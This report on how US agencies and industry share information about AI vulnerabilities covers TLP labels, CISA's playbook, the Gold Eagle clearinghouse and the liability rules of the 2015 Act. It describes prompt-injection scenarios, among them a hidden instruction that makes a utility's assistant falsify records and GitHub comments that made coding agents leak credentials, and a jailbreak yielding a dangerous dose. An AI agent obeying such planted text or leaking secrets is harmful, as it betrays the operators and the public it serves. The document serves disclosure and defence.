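WaterISAC marked its notice "TLP:CLEAR". The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of labels that senders use to limit who else may see a message. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains the definitions. The labels are separate from government secrecy classifications, and reading a labeled message does not require a security clearance.

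The choice of label could decide whether the utility hears anything. Suppose CISA sends a warning to the company that sells the assistant.

| Label | Who may see the message | What the vendor could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | Nothing beyond what those people can do themselves |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Tell its own engineers |
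| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need to know | Also warn the utility |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | Also tell other companies that sell AI assistants |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Publish the warning |

The vendor can therefore pass a warning marked AMBER to its customers, but not one marked AMBER+STRICT. Under the stricter label, it could still turn off automatic closing for everyone, but it could not tell the utility why someone should inspect the pumps. To do that, it would have to ask CISA to relax the label.

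The protocol relies on trust. A company that ignores a label usually breaks no law, but senders may leave it out of the next warning. Senders whose warnings have leaked may choose a stricter label than the message needs, and small customers at the end of the chain are then the most likely to miss the warning.

### The JCDC playbook

On 14 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which gives guidance on sharing information about AI vulnerabilities and attacks on AI systems. CISA wrote it for the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a group through which the agency plans joint defences with companies and other governments. Developers and operators outside the group can also send in information.

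The playbook has one checklist for routine sharing and another for a particular incident or vulnerability. The routine checklist covers malicious activity, trends, assessments and research that partners are about to publish. It is meant to have a laboratory mention a new style of prompt injection before anyone has tied it to a product.

The checklist for incidents and vulnerabilities is far more detailed. Under nine headings, CISA requests, among other things:

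- the model's name, version, developer and source, and any agent or third-party platform involved;
- the prompt that caused the trouble, with the model's response;
- the outside systems that the model could reach directly;
- the number and type of users affected, and the critical sectors at risk;
- the state of any mitigation, including whether someone has rolled the model back to an earlier version.

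This would describe the flaw in the assistant fairly well. The question about outside systems would bring out the crucial fact that the model can write to the maintenance records. But CISA doesn't ask how many times the attack was tried and how often it worked, so its engineers could receive a fully completed checklist and still dismiss an attack that works only occasionally.

CISA welcomes incomplete checklists. It prefers that partners send unpublished attack methods through its vulnerability reporting form, because they are too sensitive for email.

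When a report arrives, CISA's staff sort, check and analyse it, remove identifying details and combine it with what they already know. They may then notify victims, share ways of detecting the attack, or publish a warning. The TLP label on the original report limits how widely they can share it with industry, state and local governments or other countries.

The playbook also excludes AI safety, which CISA defines to include risks to human life, health, property and the environment. The assistant's flaw should still qualify, since an attacker who exploited it would corrupt a utility's records. But if a patient can get the hospital's advice system to recommend a dangerous dose without breaching any security control, the hospital's most serious AI problem may fall outside the playbook, the only reporting guide CISA wrote for AI systems.

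Everything in the playbook is voluntary for both CISA and its partners. Developers need not report flaws, and CISA neither promises to warn operators about them nor sets itself a deadline. The 2015 Act protects only some of the information in a full checklist, which may make a company's lawyers cautious.

### The AI-ISAC

The AI Action Plan proposed an AI-ISAC, a permanent body for this kind of exchange under the Department of Homeland Security. In February 2026, just over six months after the plan came out, Nick Andersen, then head of CISA's cybersecurity division, told Nextgov that officials were still choosing between "a couple of different options" for it. He did not know when it would launch.

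One open question was how much control industry should have over the center. Existing ISACs belong to their members, and companies share information with them partly because ISACs are not part of the government. A center under the department's control might get intelligence from agencies more easily but have more trouble getting candid reports from developers. Andersen spoke of finding the right balance between government and industry leadership.

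Officials also worried about duplication. Andersen did not want to copy something that private companies already had, or to set up a center that suited the AI industry so badly that the industry would create what he called "a separate, parallel group". IT-ISAC argues for using existing centers on similar grounds. A bank that already receives alerts from its own ISAC might get the same warning twice, or not at all because each center assumed the other would send it.

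A water ISAC consists largely of water utilities, whereas Cybersecurity Dive described the AI-ISAC as a center for the AI industry. In that account, AI companies would exchange information and brief the government, and federal agencies could then alert operators to threats, including vulnerabilities in AI models. The center could give laboratories a place to coordinate when the same hidden sentence fools several of their models. But a utility would still depend on an agency to decide that a laboratory's briefing was worth passing on.

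In a simple arrangement, the AI-ISAC would gather findings from developers and sector ISACs would deliver them to their members. WaterISAC, for example, already knows which of its members to call. But it would also need to know which products contain the affected model, and the model's developer may be the only party with a list of the companies that build on it.

### Gold Eagle's mandate

Gold Eagle began with Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The section gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and operators that volunteered. The clearinghouse was to stop participants from scanning the same software twice, find and confirm vulnerabilities, and coordinate their repair and the distribution of patches. Gold Eagle launched on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline.

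The Treasury Department houses the clearinghouse. CISA helps run it and handles the disclosure of flaws. The Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, also takes part. Under the order, the Treasury secretary consults that department through the director of the NSA, but the government has not explained the NSA's day-to-day role in the clearinghouse.

That silence may matter to a company with an unpatched flaw to report, because the NSA also uses flaws for espionage. CISA's assurance about the Vulnerabilities Equities Process covers reports made through CISA's disclosure programme. The agencies have not said publicly whether it also covers flaws Gold Eagle finds with its own scans.

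The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle would work with "the existing authorities and resources of the federal government". In practice, Gold Eagle cannot order a vendor to write a patch or a hospital to install one, and it started with no publicly disclosed budget of its own.

### From report to patch

If a security company's AI model found the flaw in how the hospitals' file-transfer program handles long file names, that would be an AI-discovered vulnerability in ordinary software, the kind of case the White House had in mind.

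The report enters through VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment. CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, built this web platform in 2020 so that finders, vendors and coordinators could discuss a flaw in one place. Anyone can submit a report, even anonymously. According to CERT/CC's *Case Handling*, the finder gets a reference number while the report waits for a coordinator. CERT/CC aims to respond within three days. Vendors need an account to see the reports that concern them.

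Public accounts differ on whether reports go first to Gold Eagle or to VINCE. The law firm Steptoe says reports arrive in VINCE and then go to Gold Eagle for sorting. CISA's August announcement put Gold Eagle first. According to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026), Gold Eagle screens incoming reports, and a VINCE case is opened for those that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure. CISA's guidance, quoted in *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, tells people to "continue to use VINCE" for traditional disclosure.

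The instructions changed again on 17 September, when CISA moved its own work to VINCE-NT, a new platform that it manages itself. Poireault (2026), in *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*, reports that CISA wants all new submissions there and is moving active cases across over several weeks, while inactive ones stay on the old system. The new platform better supports cases with many vendors, which could help when one flaw affects several AI laboratories. But CISA's announcement, as Poireault describes it, does not cover what happens to Gold Eagle's intake, which the White House had placed on the university's platform.

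Soon after the move, CISA was also losing Lindsey Cerkovnik, its vulnerability response chief, after nearly six years, DiMolfetta reported in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (2026).

After a report arrives, someone has to confirm that the long file name lets an attacker run commands. Software also checks for duplicate reports, since other companies may have used the same models to examine the same program. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* cites a senior White House official as saying that engineers from industry and government then rank the flaws and work on repairs. The official also expected to use closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos to search for flaws.

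The final step is to get the result to hospitals. Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* quotes the White House as promising "prioritized and actionable threat and remediation information" for defenders in government and the private sector. At launch, this step was the least finished. Gold Eagle was already receiving and checking reports, but its administrators were still building a way to send them out without leaks, so a hospital could contribute before it could count on getting anything back.

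### AI-discovered flaws, or flaws in AI

The wording of the executive order and of the national cyber director's launch remarks suggests that Gold Eagle is a channel for vulnerabilities discovered by AI. CISA's fact sheet of 14 August refers to "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting", which describes how a flaw is found rather than what kind of system has it. None of the three gives the clearinghouse the job of collecting weaknesses in AI models.

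Gold Eagle could still accept reports of some AI vulnerabilities. If a model found that the login page of the bank's chatbot let anyone in without a password, the report would describe a software flaw discovered by AI, and Gold Eagle would have no obvious reason to refuse it. It is less certain that Gold Eagle would accept a report of the hidden instruction that fools the utility's assistant. An automated testing tool might well discover it, but whoever sorted the report would have to accept that obeying text in a document counts as a software vulnerability. A jailbreak that produces a dangerous dose probably wouldn't count as one.

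Admission would not fully solve the problem either, because the order has the clearinghouse distribute patches, and prompt injection has no complete patch. Gold Eagle would need to send operators a mitigation, such as turning off automatic closing, and ask them to check old records. Its stated purpose includes "remediation information", so it could do this, but its public descriptions focus on finding and fixing code.

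A researcher who finds the assistant's flaw by hand should report it through CISA's ordinary disclosure programme. That programme explicitly covers AI and is a clearer route than the newer channel, even though the newer channel has "AI" in its official description.

### What the government has published about results

The White House said at launch that Gold Eagle had "already begun to intake and prioritize" vulnerabilities from across industries. By early December 2026, the government had not published how many reports it had received, flaws it had confirmed, patches it had distributed or operators it had warned, so outsiders could not yet tell whether Gold Eagle had helped any hospital patch its servers sooner.

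Little is publicly known about who participates in Gold Eagle. According to SC Media, the White House mentioned open-source organisations and critical infrastructure companies without naming them. Paul Hastings' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse* noted that the private companies involved were still unknown. WaterISAC has identified itself as a participant, which gives Gold Eagle at least one established route to small water utilities.

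A company deciding whether to join would want to know much more. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists the gaps in the announcement:

- which software the clearinghouse will test, and whether it will share every flaw in the same way;
- which operators will see the findings;
- how long participants will keep a flaw to themselves, and what they will publish afterwards;
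- whether a software company may tell its customers about a flaw that it finds through the programme;
- whether vendors must write patches and operators must install them;
- how the programme will deal with components from other suppliers and with systems that are hard to update.

The rule on whether vendors may tell customers about flaws would affect small operators most. If a vendor learned through Gold Eagle of a flaw in its product but the terms barred it from telling anyone outside, a utility that had not joined might know less than it would have under the old arrangements. Terms that let vendors warn their customers could help that utility even if it had never heard of Gold Eagle.

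### Critics and officials

Some critics doubt the country needed a new clearinghouse. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was already "doing a great job". Stamos would rather restore CISA's lost staff and partnerships, because Congress had made CISA responsible for spreading awareness of vulnerabilities. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at the Department of Homeland Security, also questioned why the government had not put the money into existing structures.

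Industry had launched three coordination projects within weeks: Akrites at the Linux Foundation, Athena at Chainguard, and Lightwell at IBM and Red Hat. CISA has responded that Gold Eagle supplements private efforts and gives VINCE tools it needs to handle AI-discovered flaws. Dan Lorenc, whose company runs Athena, hoped the projects could work together and expected "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". Finders would need one because they have five possible places to report a flaw.

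The private projects mainly serve software companies and open-source maintainers, so a small hospital may get more from the government. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, argued in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that sharing what AI finds could "level the playing field" for local governments and other operators that can't identify threats alone. Lorenc thought that telling people about a flaw and what to do about it was an important job for government. Both arguments depend on the distribution system, which was unfinished at launch.

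Reports may arrive faster than people can assess them. Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for handling vulnerabilities, told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC lacks the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. Paul Ruggiero of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which includes CERT/CC, said VINCE would use automation and AI to analyse and rank reports before they reached the analysts.

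An invented example shows how much depends on those tools. Suppose 100 reports arrive each working day and the analysts can assess 80. The queue grows by 20 a day, so after 90 working days it holds 1,800 reports, and a new one waits

1,800 / 80 = 22.5 working days.

Suppose software removes duplicates first. In Echo's experiment with three AI models, that would have cut the number of findings by about 15 percent. The same reduction here would leave 85 reports a day. After 90 days the queue would hold 450 reports, and a new one would wait less than six days. This would help a great deal here, although the queue would keep growing. The reduction should be larger when hundreds of people run the same models on the same programs.

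Experts disagree about how much of the checking AI can do. Lorenc called the concern about validation "probably a bit outdated", because companies have become better at separating real flaws from false ones. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, which Moussouris wrote in July, argues that people still do most of the checking and fixing. It cites Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, which then showed 97 patches for nearly 1,600 valid flaws. Even if Lorenc is right about checking, repair has remained the bottleneck. By November, the patched share had roughly doubled, but Anthropic had reported so many more flaws that the number without a known patch had roughly tripled.

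Moussouris also expects little from the effort to prevent duplicate scanning, because "deconfliction only works on the people inside the tent". Researchers outside the effort will still choose what to scan and whom to tell. Federal agencies could at least stop repeating one another's scans, which the White House included among Gold Eagle's aims.

Flaws are also hard to rank centrally because, as Moussouris points out, at least two of the four criteria in CISA's own directive on patching priorities depend on the organisation. A flaw in the file-transfer program may be urgent for a hospital that sends scans through it all night and trivial for a bank that has a copy on one disconnected machine. Andersen, by then acting director of CISA, has called for "ruthless prioritization", and the government does know things that a hospital doesn't, such as which flaws foreign hackers are using. It would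 be sensible for Gold Eagle to supply that information and let each operator decide what it means for its own systems.

Gold Eagle could also become a target, because anyone who broke into a database of unpatched flaws from many companies would not have to find the flaws themselves. Officials acknowledged the danger of leaks when they described the distribution system, but they have not published its safeguards. Companies have a fair reason to ask about them, since Luta Security notes that CISA left access keys to its Amazon cloud accounts in a public code repository for six months.

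Critics were also unhappy that the Treasury was leading the clearinghouse. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, which may explain the choice. But Moussouris argued that vulnerability coordination depends on trust, which researchers and vendors have built over decades with CERT/CC and CISA, not with the Treasury. CISA's prominent part in running the clearinghouse may reduce this problem, but a bank may still hesitate to report its own weaknesses to a programme housed in the department responsible for financial policy. A cybersecurity lawyer warned that doing so could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits (Pape, 2026, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*).

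Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies would hesitate most when a flaw had no fix yet. Many AI vulnerabilities do not yet have a fix.

Moussouris asked the government to record repair rates and patching times before the programme grew, so that people could later judge whether it had helped. The agencies could do this without naming any vulnerable products. The most useful figure for operators would be the time between a report's arrival and the first warning to those who run the software.

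### The channels compared

| Channel | What it carries | Who receives it | Speed | AI vulnerabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA advisories | Affected products, risks and mitigations | Anyone | Often weeks or months after a report; from 45 days if the vendor does not cooperate | Yes, explicitly |
| Exploited-vulnerabilities catalogue | Flaws that attackers have used | Anyone; federal agencies may have deadlines | After attacks have begun | Yes, if they have a CVE identifier and a clear remedy |
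| Automated indicator feed | Traces of attacks, such as internet addresses | Participating organisations | Potentially minutes | Rarely; it carries signs of attacks on AI systems |
| Sector ISACs | Alerts with advice for one sector | Members, and sometimes the public | Potentially hours or days after the ISAC learns of a flaw | Yes, if someone tells them |
| JCDC playbook | Reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities | CISA, then others as the TLP label allows | No deadline | Yes, but not safety problems |
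| AI-ISAC | Threats to AI systems, including model vulnerabilities | Undecided | Still in development in February 2026 | Yes, as proposed |
| Gold Eagle | Software flaws that AI has discovered, and their repairs | Vendors, agencies and operators; terms unpublished | Unpublished | Only if they count as software flaws |

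## Legal protection for firms that share

Most of the channels to operators depend on firms volunteering what they know, and a firm's lawyers usually review what it sends. Suppose a bank finds that its chatbot gives out balances to anyone who poses as an auditor. Its engineers want to tell the vendor, CISA and other banks immediately, but its lawyers see the message as a written admission that the bank ran an unsafe product and knew it. Congress passed the 2015 Act largely to overcome this caution. The Act clearly covers vulnerabilities that AI discovers in ordinary software, but it covers only some AI vulnerabilities.

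### What the lawyers fear

A customer might sue a firm for sharing a report that contained personal details, or the vendor might sue because the warning reduced its sales. Under the U.S. Code, a court must promptly dismiss any claim against a private firm for sharing or receiving a cyber threat indicator in accordance with the Act. This immunity covers only the sharing, so customers whose bank balances leaked because of the flaw could still sue the bank over the leak.

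The immunity also has conditions. The bank must share for a cybersecurity purpose, and the U.S. Code requires it to protect the information from unauthorised access and remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The bank could send the transcript that shows the trick, but it would have to delete the customers' names and balances. If it reports to the federal government, it must normally use the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) process, which accepts web forms and email as well as automated feeds. CISA's *NonFederal Entity Sharing Guidance April 2024 Update* (2024) notes that the Act permits some sharing that its liability protection does not cover. The bank could therefore lawfully email an FBI agent instead, but it would be easier to sue for doing so.

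Contracts are a weak point in the Act's protection. The Act lets firms share "notwithstanding any other provision of law", but another clause preserves existing contracts and terms of service. If the water utility had promised its assistant's vendor not to discuss faults in the product, the vendor could argue that the promise still held. The utility might win, but a company with only two technicians won't want to pay for the legal dispute. Recipients must also respect any lawful limits the sender sets on further sharing. A vendor that passed a TLP:AMBER+STRICT warning to its customers could lose the Act's protection.

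The AI laboratories probably worry about antitrust law more than the bank does. If two competing laboratories discuss a hidden sentence that can be used to attack both their models, their lawyers will consider how a court would view the conversation. The U.S. Code exempts private firms from antitrust law when they exchange indicators or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose, or help one another prevent or investigate an attack. The exemption does not cover fixing prices, dividing up markets or exchanging competitive plans. The laboratories could therefore compare attacks and filters, but an agreement to hold back their next models until both had a fix would be riskier, even if safety were the only motive.

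Anything a firm sends to an agency may become a government record, which a journalist, a competitor or an attacker can request under the Freedom of Information Act. Information shared under the 2015 Act is exempt from federal and state disclosure requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). An attacker therefore could not learn how to attack the utility's assistant by requesting CISA's file on it.

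A firm can lose privilege, the right to keep certain communications such as a lawyer's advice out of court, by showing them to outsiders. If the bank's lawyers commissioned the investigation of the chatbot, they might fear that sending the findings to CISA would let a plaintiff demand the whole file. Under the U.S. Code's *Cybersecurity* (2018) chapter, giving an indicator to the federal government does not waive privilege. That clause does not cover sharing with other firms, so the bank would have a weaker claim to privilege if it sent the same findings to its ISAC.

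A regulator might treat a candid report as evidence. The Act bars federal, state and local governments from using a shared indicator to regulate a firm's lawful activity, including through enforcement action, but they may use it when developing rules on information system security. A banking supervisor could therefore use the report to write new rules for chatbots, but could not fine the bank based on it. The supervisor could still ask about the chatbot at the next inspection and act on the answer.

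The U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title counts local governments that supply water, gas or electricity as private entities, so a town-owned utility gets the same immunity as a privately owned one. It does not count foreign governments as private entities, so if OpenAI reported a flaw to the UK AI Security Institute, the Act would not protect OpenAI, though the Act would not forbid the report either.

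The Act also does not require anyone to share an indicator, or to warn others or take action after receiving one. The water utility could not use it to complain that a vendor had failed to share information.

### Which AI flaws the definitions cover

These protections apply only to a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure". The U.S. Code defines an indicator as information "necessary to describe or identify" one of several things, including a security vulnerability and a method of defeating a security control. Both depend on the definition of a security control, which is a safeguard against "an unauthorized effort to adversely affect" the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system or its information.

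The file-name flaw in the hospitals' file-transfer program easily fits the definitions, since it lets a stranger run commands on the server. The definitions do not depend on who or what found the flaw, so it fits even if an AI model found it.

Prompt injection that leaks data is also clearly covered in most cases. The attacker wants information that the bank keeps confidential, and the injected text bypasses the bank's rules on who may see it. The hidden instruction in the pump supplier's bulletin qualifies too, because an outsider can use it to falsify records. A lawyer could also cite the clause on tricking a legitimate user into "unwittingly" helping to defeat a control. That clause describes a phishing email, and it is unclear whether an AI assistant counts as a user, but the other clauses are enough without it.

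The word "necessary" limits what a firm can safely include. The prompt, the model's version and the tools it could reach all help to describe the flaw. A list of the vendor's customers probably doesn't help describe it, although an agency would need the list to warn those customers.

It is doubtful that the legal protection covers sharing a jailbreak that yields dangerous instructions. If someone gets a chatbot to explain how to contaminate a reservoir, no data leaks and the chatbot's records stay intact. The developer's filter protects the public rather than the system, so it may not be a security control, in which case a way around it isn't a security vulnerability. Congress also excluded from "cybersecurity threat" any action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service", which may describe a jailbreak on an ordinary consumer account. The same definition excludes actions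 that the First Amendment protects, and lawyers could argue that these include an attack made up entirely of typed sentences.

One could reasonably argue, though, that a jailbreak damages the system's integrity, because the developer set the system to refuse and the user made it do otherwise without permission. The argument is much stronger when the model can take actions as well as produce text. If a patient's jailbreak made the hospital's advice system alter a prescription in the records, the flaw would qualify on the same grounds as the false inspections. If the system only recommended a dangerous dose, a cautious lawyer would probably not rely on the Act.

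A model that behaves unreliably without an attacker generally falls outside the Act's definitions. For example, a hospital's AI system might misread scans from a new machine. This could seriously harm patients, but nobody has attacked the system and no security control has failed. The hospital may still tell other hospitals, since the Act does not limit otherwise lawful activity, but the Act would not protect it for doing so.

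The hospital might have that protection for a while, because an indicator can include "anomalous activity that appears to indicate the existence of a security vulnerability". A report about the errors should qualify as long as it looks like someone poisoned the training data. Once the hospital traces the errors to the new machine, a follow-up report probably would not qualify, although other hospitals would find it more useful.

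Advice on what to do is often easier to protect. A defensive measure is an action or technique, applied to a system, that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. Turning off automatic closing and filtering white text out of bulletins both qualify. Congress excluded measures that destroy or substantially harm someone else's system without consent. A bank that planted hidden text on its website to make attackers' AI agents delete their own files would get no protection for sharing that technique.

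The Congressional Research Service points out that the Act does not specifically address AI, and that some observers want Congress to expand the definitions. It makes a similar point about the technology that runs physical equipment. The second point is puzzling, because the definition of "information system" expressly includes industrial control systems, which would cover the utility's pump controllers.

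Michael Daniel, the former White House cybersecurity coordinator, leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Daniel says one could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover "a lot of what we need for AI", but he would still add terms for things such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation mainly hurts the developer, so operators would gain more from a definition that made clear whether jailbreaks are covered.

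### A law that keeps expiring

Congress gave the Act a life of almost ten years. Since then, it has survived on extensions attached to government funding bills.

| Date | What happened | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2015 | The Act took effect | 30 September 2025 |
| 30 September 2025 | The Act lapsed | None |
| 12 November 2025 | A stopgap law renewed it | 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | The Act lapsed again, for a few days | None |
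| 3 February 2026 | A spending law renewed it | 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | Another stopgap extended it | 11 December 2026 |

The most recent extension is in a bill that the House introduced on 8 December, three days before the Act was due to expire. The bill would fund the government through 19 March 2027 and extend the Act again (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, writes that the law has lapsed "a handful of times" in two years. But the dates show two lapses, and *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) gives the same count.

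When the Act lapses, information that firms shared while it was in force stays protected under the U.S. Code section on the Act's effective period. But a bank that discovered a flaw in its chatbot on 2 October 2025, during a lapse, had to decide whether to share it without knowing if Congress would later protect reports made during the gap. Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security Committee, introduced a bill that would have done so.

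Long-term renewal has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the committee, has blocked it. Paul told Roll Call that he would support renewal if Congress adopted his amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He has been angry about CISA's efforts under President Biden to influence how platforms moderated posts, including those about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Peters accuses him of confusing the agency with the Act, which has the same initials. The amendment deals with a different problem, because a bank's report about its chatbot does not involve officials telling a platform which posts to remove.

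*Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a coalition of 35 industry groups pressing Congress to extend the protections. They want a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a renewal of several years, and experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, also favour a long-term one.

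A ten-year renewal without changes would end the cycle of lapses but could leave the doubt about jailbreaks unresolved until 2035. Daniel recommends renewing the current text for a medium term while Congress updates it for AI, which seems a sensible compromise. The deadlock may ease in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate and Paul gives up the chair. Matishak reports that Senator Maggie Hassan is expected to succeed him. She co-sponsored one of Peters's ten-year extension bills.

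### Whether sharing fell during the lapses

The Congressional Research Service warns that without the Act, firms may be less willing to share and the market for some cybersecurity services may collapse. The Act has briefly lapsed twice, but neither the Service nor Roll Call gives figures on how much firms shared during those lapses. Daniel has not seen "too much change", but suspects that the uncertainty has discouraged new organisations from starting to share. This is one informed observer's impression, and the Alliance's members had already decided to share.

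Any figures on sharing during the six-week lapse would be hard to interpret. Firms exchange a lot of information privately, where nobody counts it. The government's automated feed is easier to count, but it declined steeply after 2020 while the Act was fully in force, so legal protection is evidently not enough to keep firms sharing. The lapse was probably too short to show whether firms need that protection, because many may have kept sharing in the expectation that Congress would renew the law.

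### Private meetings with the government

Firms and officials also share what they know in meetings. The Federal Advisory Committee Act normally requires groups that advise federal agencies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and keep public records. Utilities can hardly discuss an unrepaired flaw in public. For almost two decades, they could use the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) instead. DHS's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2023) exempted the council's activities from the act, so representatives of 16 sectors could meet officials privately and at short notice.

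DHS ended CIPAC in March 2025. CISA's archived notice *CIPAC 2022 Charter Renewal* (2023) links the decision to a presidential order from the previous month. The sector councils then had no exemption for almost 16 months. CISA could still work with companies through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, but a former CISA official argues in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration* that nothing replaced the councils as a regular forum for operators.

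On 1 July 2026 DHS published its replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). It keeps the sector councils and adds cross-sector, industry and regional ones. A cross-sector council would be a suitable place to discuss a weakness in a model that banks, hospitals and water utilities all use, and the former official suggests AI threats as a possible subject. The director of CISA can now approve or remove members directly, which could bring in people the old councils excluded but could also make members reluctant to criticise the agency. AFCEA, an association for military and security communications specialists, reports that meetings remain closed to the public, although CISA must post the agendas.

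Industry's main complaint is the risk of lawsuits. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that ANCHOR-CI omits the liability protections CIPAC gave participants. WaterISAC's Jennifer Lyn Walker calls their absence "concerning" in the center's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration*. CyberScoop reported that the American Public Power Association had told Congress the old protections were critical to open discussion.

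The source of those protections is unclear. The charter exempted CIPAC from the advisory committee law, which governs how groups meet, not whether anyone can sue them. Only Congress can grant immunity from antitrust claims, so a department cannot do it by charter. Participants may have been thinking of the 2015 Act, which already protected firms that exchanged indicators, whether at CIPAC meetings or elsewhere. If so, renewing the Act would protect them more than rewriting the ANCHOR-CI notice would.

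Even with the Act in force, a council meeting has legal risks. The Act should protect the utility if it describes its assistant's flaw to other firms in the room. Protection is less certain for what it tells the officials present, because the information would not reach them through the DHS reporting process. The former CISA official also points out that council records are still subject to the Freedom of Information Act despite the exemption, contrary to a common belief, so a firm would need some other protection for its slides.

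One possibility is the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) programme, which is based on a 2002 law with no expiry date. According to *PCII Protections from Disclosure*, if an operator volunteers information to the government and the programme accepts it, the law protects that information from public-records requests, regulatory use and civil litigation. The programme's definition includes attacks and similar conduct that threaten public health or safety, according to CISA's *PCII Program Frequently Asked Questions*. A jailbreak that makes the hospital's advice system recommend a dangerous dose may therefore fit this programme better than the 2015 Act.

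The programme protects only information sent to the government, not information that one hospital shares with another. Only trained officials and their contractors can see the protected information, so the government would have to write a separate warning, without identifying the source, before other hospitals could learn of the jailbreak.

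## Why developers withhold or delay

Legal protection removes only some of a developer's reasons to stay silent. A developer that warns about its own product can lose sales, while its customers get most of the benefit. The best-documented recent cases involve vulnerabilities in coding agents, which are language models that read, write and test software.

### Three bounties and no reported advisory

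A bank's software team might connect a coding agent to GitHub, Microsoft's platform for storing and developing code. The agent can then start work automatically whenever someone proposes a change or reports a bug. On a public project, that person can be a stranger, and the agent may have access to the project's passwords and keys while it reads what the stranger wrote.

Aonan Guan, a security engineer, found that instructions planted in such text could make an Anthropic agent reveal the keys. Guan and researchers at Johns Hopkins University got agents from Google and GitHub to do the same. The water utility's assistant does a different job but has the same weakness.

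Guan's *Comment and Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), published on 15 April, describes how each company responded. Most of the dates come from Lyons' *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (2026). The dates of Google's fix and of the report to GitHub come from VibecodedThis' *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*, a less established source.

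| Developer and product | Dates | Bounty | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code Security Review | Reported October 2025, bounty paid in November | $100 | Rated the flaw 9.4 (critical), blocked one command, added a warning to the documentation |
| Google, Gemini CLI Action | Repaired in late 2025 | $1,337 | Gave the model extra instructions to guard against the attack |
| GitHub, Copilot Agent | Reported February 2026, bounty paid in March | $500 | Closed the report, reopened it after Guan objected, then called the flaw a known limitation of the design |

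Lyons reported that none of the three developers had assigned a CVE identifier, published an advisory or answered Lyons's questions. Later in April, *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* found that there were still no CVE identifiers or advisories.

Anthropic did give some warning. It told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", and it advised customers in its documentation to use the tool only on changes from people they trust. This is good advice, and a team installing the tool for the first time might well read it, but a team that had installed it the previous summer had little reason to open the documentation again.

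The fixes were also incomplete. In SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan said the attack on Anthropic's tool should still work in principle with different wording, though Guan had not tried a full bypass. Google's agent kept all the abilities that had made the attack dangerous.

Users of old versions did not get even these repairs. A project can "pin" a tool to one version, often so that an update can't break anything. Guan told Lyons that some users had pinned a vulnerable version and might never learn that it was vulnerable. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* adds that scanners will not flag a flaw that has no CVE identifier. A hospital's software team could therefore keep running the old version until it updated for an unrelated reason. Not every project was at risk,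 because GitHub by default withholds a project's keys from jobs triggered by an outsider's proposed change, which blocks at least one form of the attack.

The researchers ended up warning some users themselves. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which Guan co-wrote, identified 4,174 automated GitHub jobs that an attacker could hijack. The team reported the flaws to the toolmakers and, where applicable, to the owners of the affected jobs, and gave them 45 days before publication. At the time of writing, it had received seven acknowledgements and seven fixes or mitigations. An advisory from each toolmaker would have reached the owners much faster.

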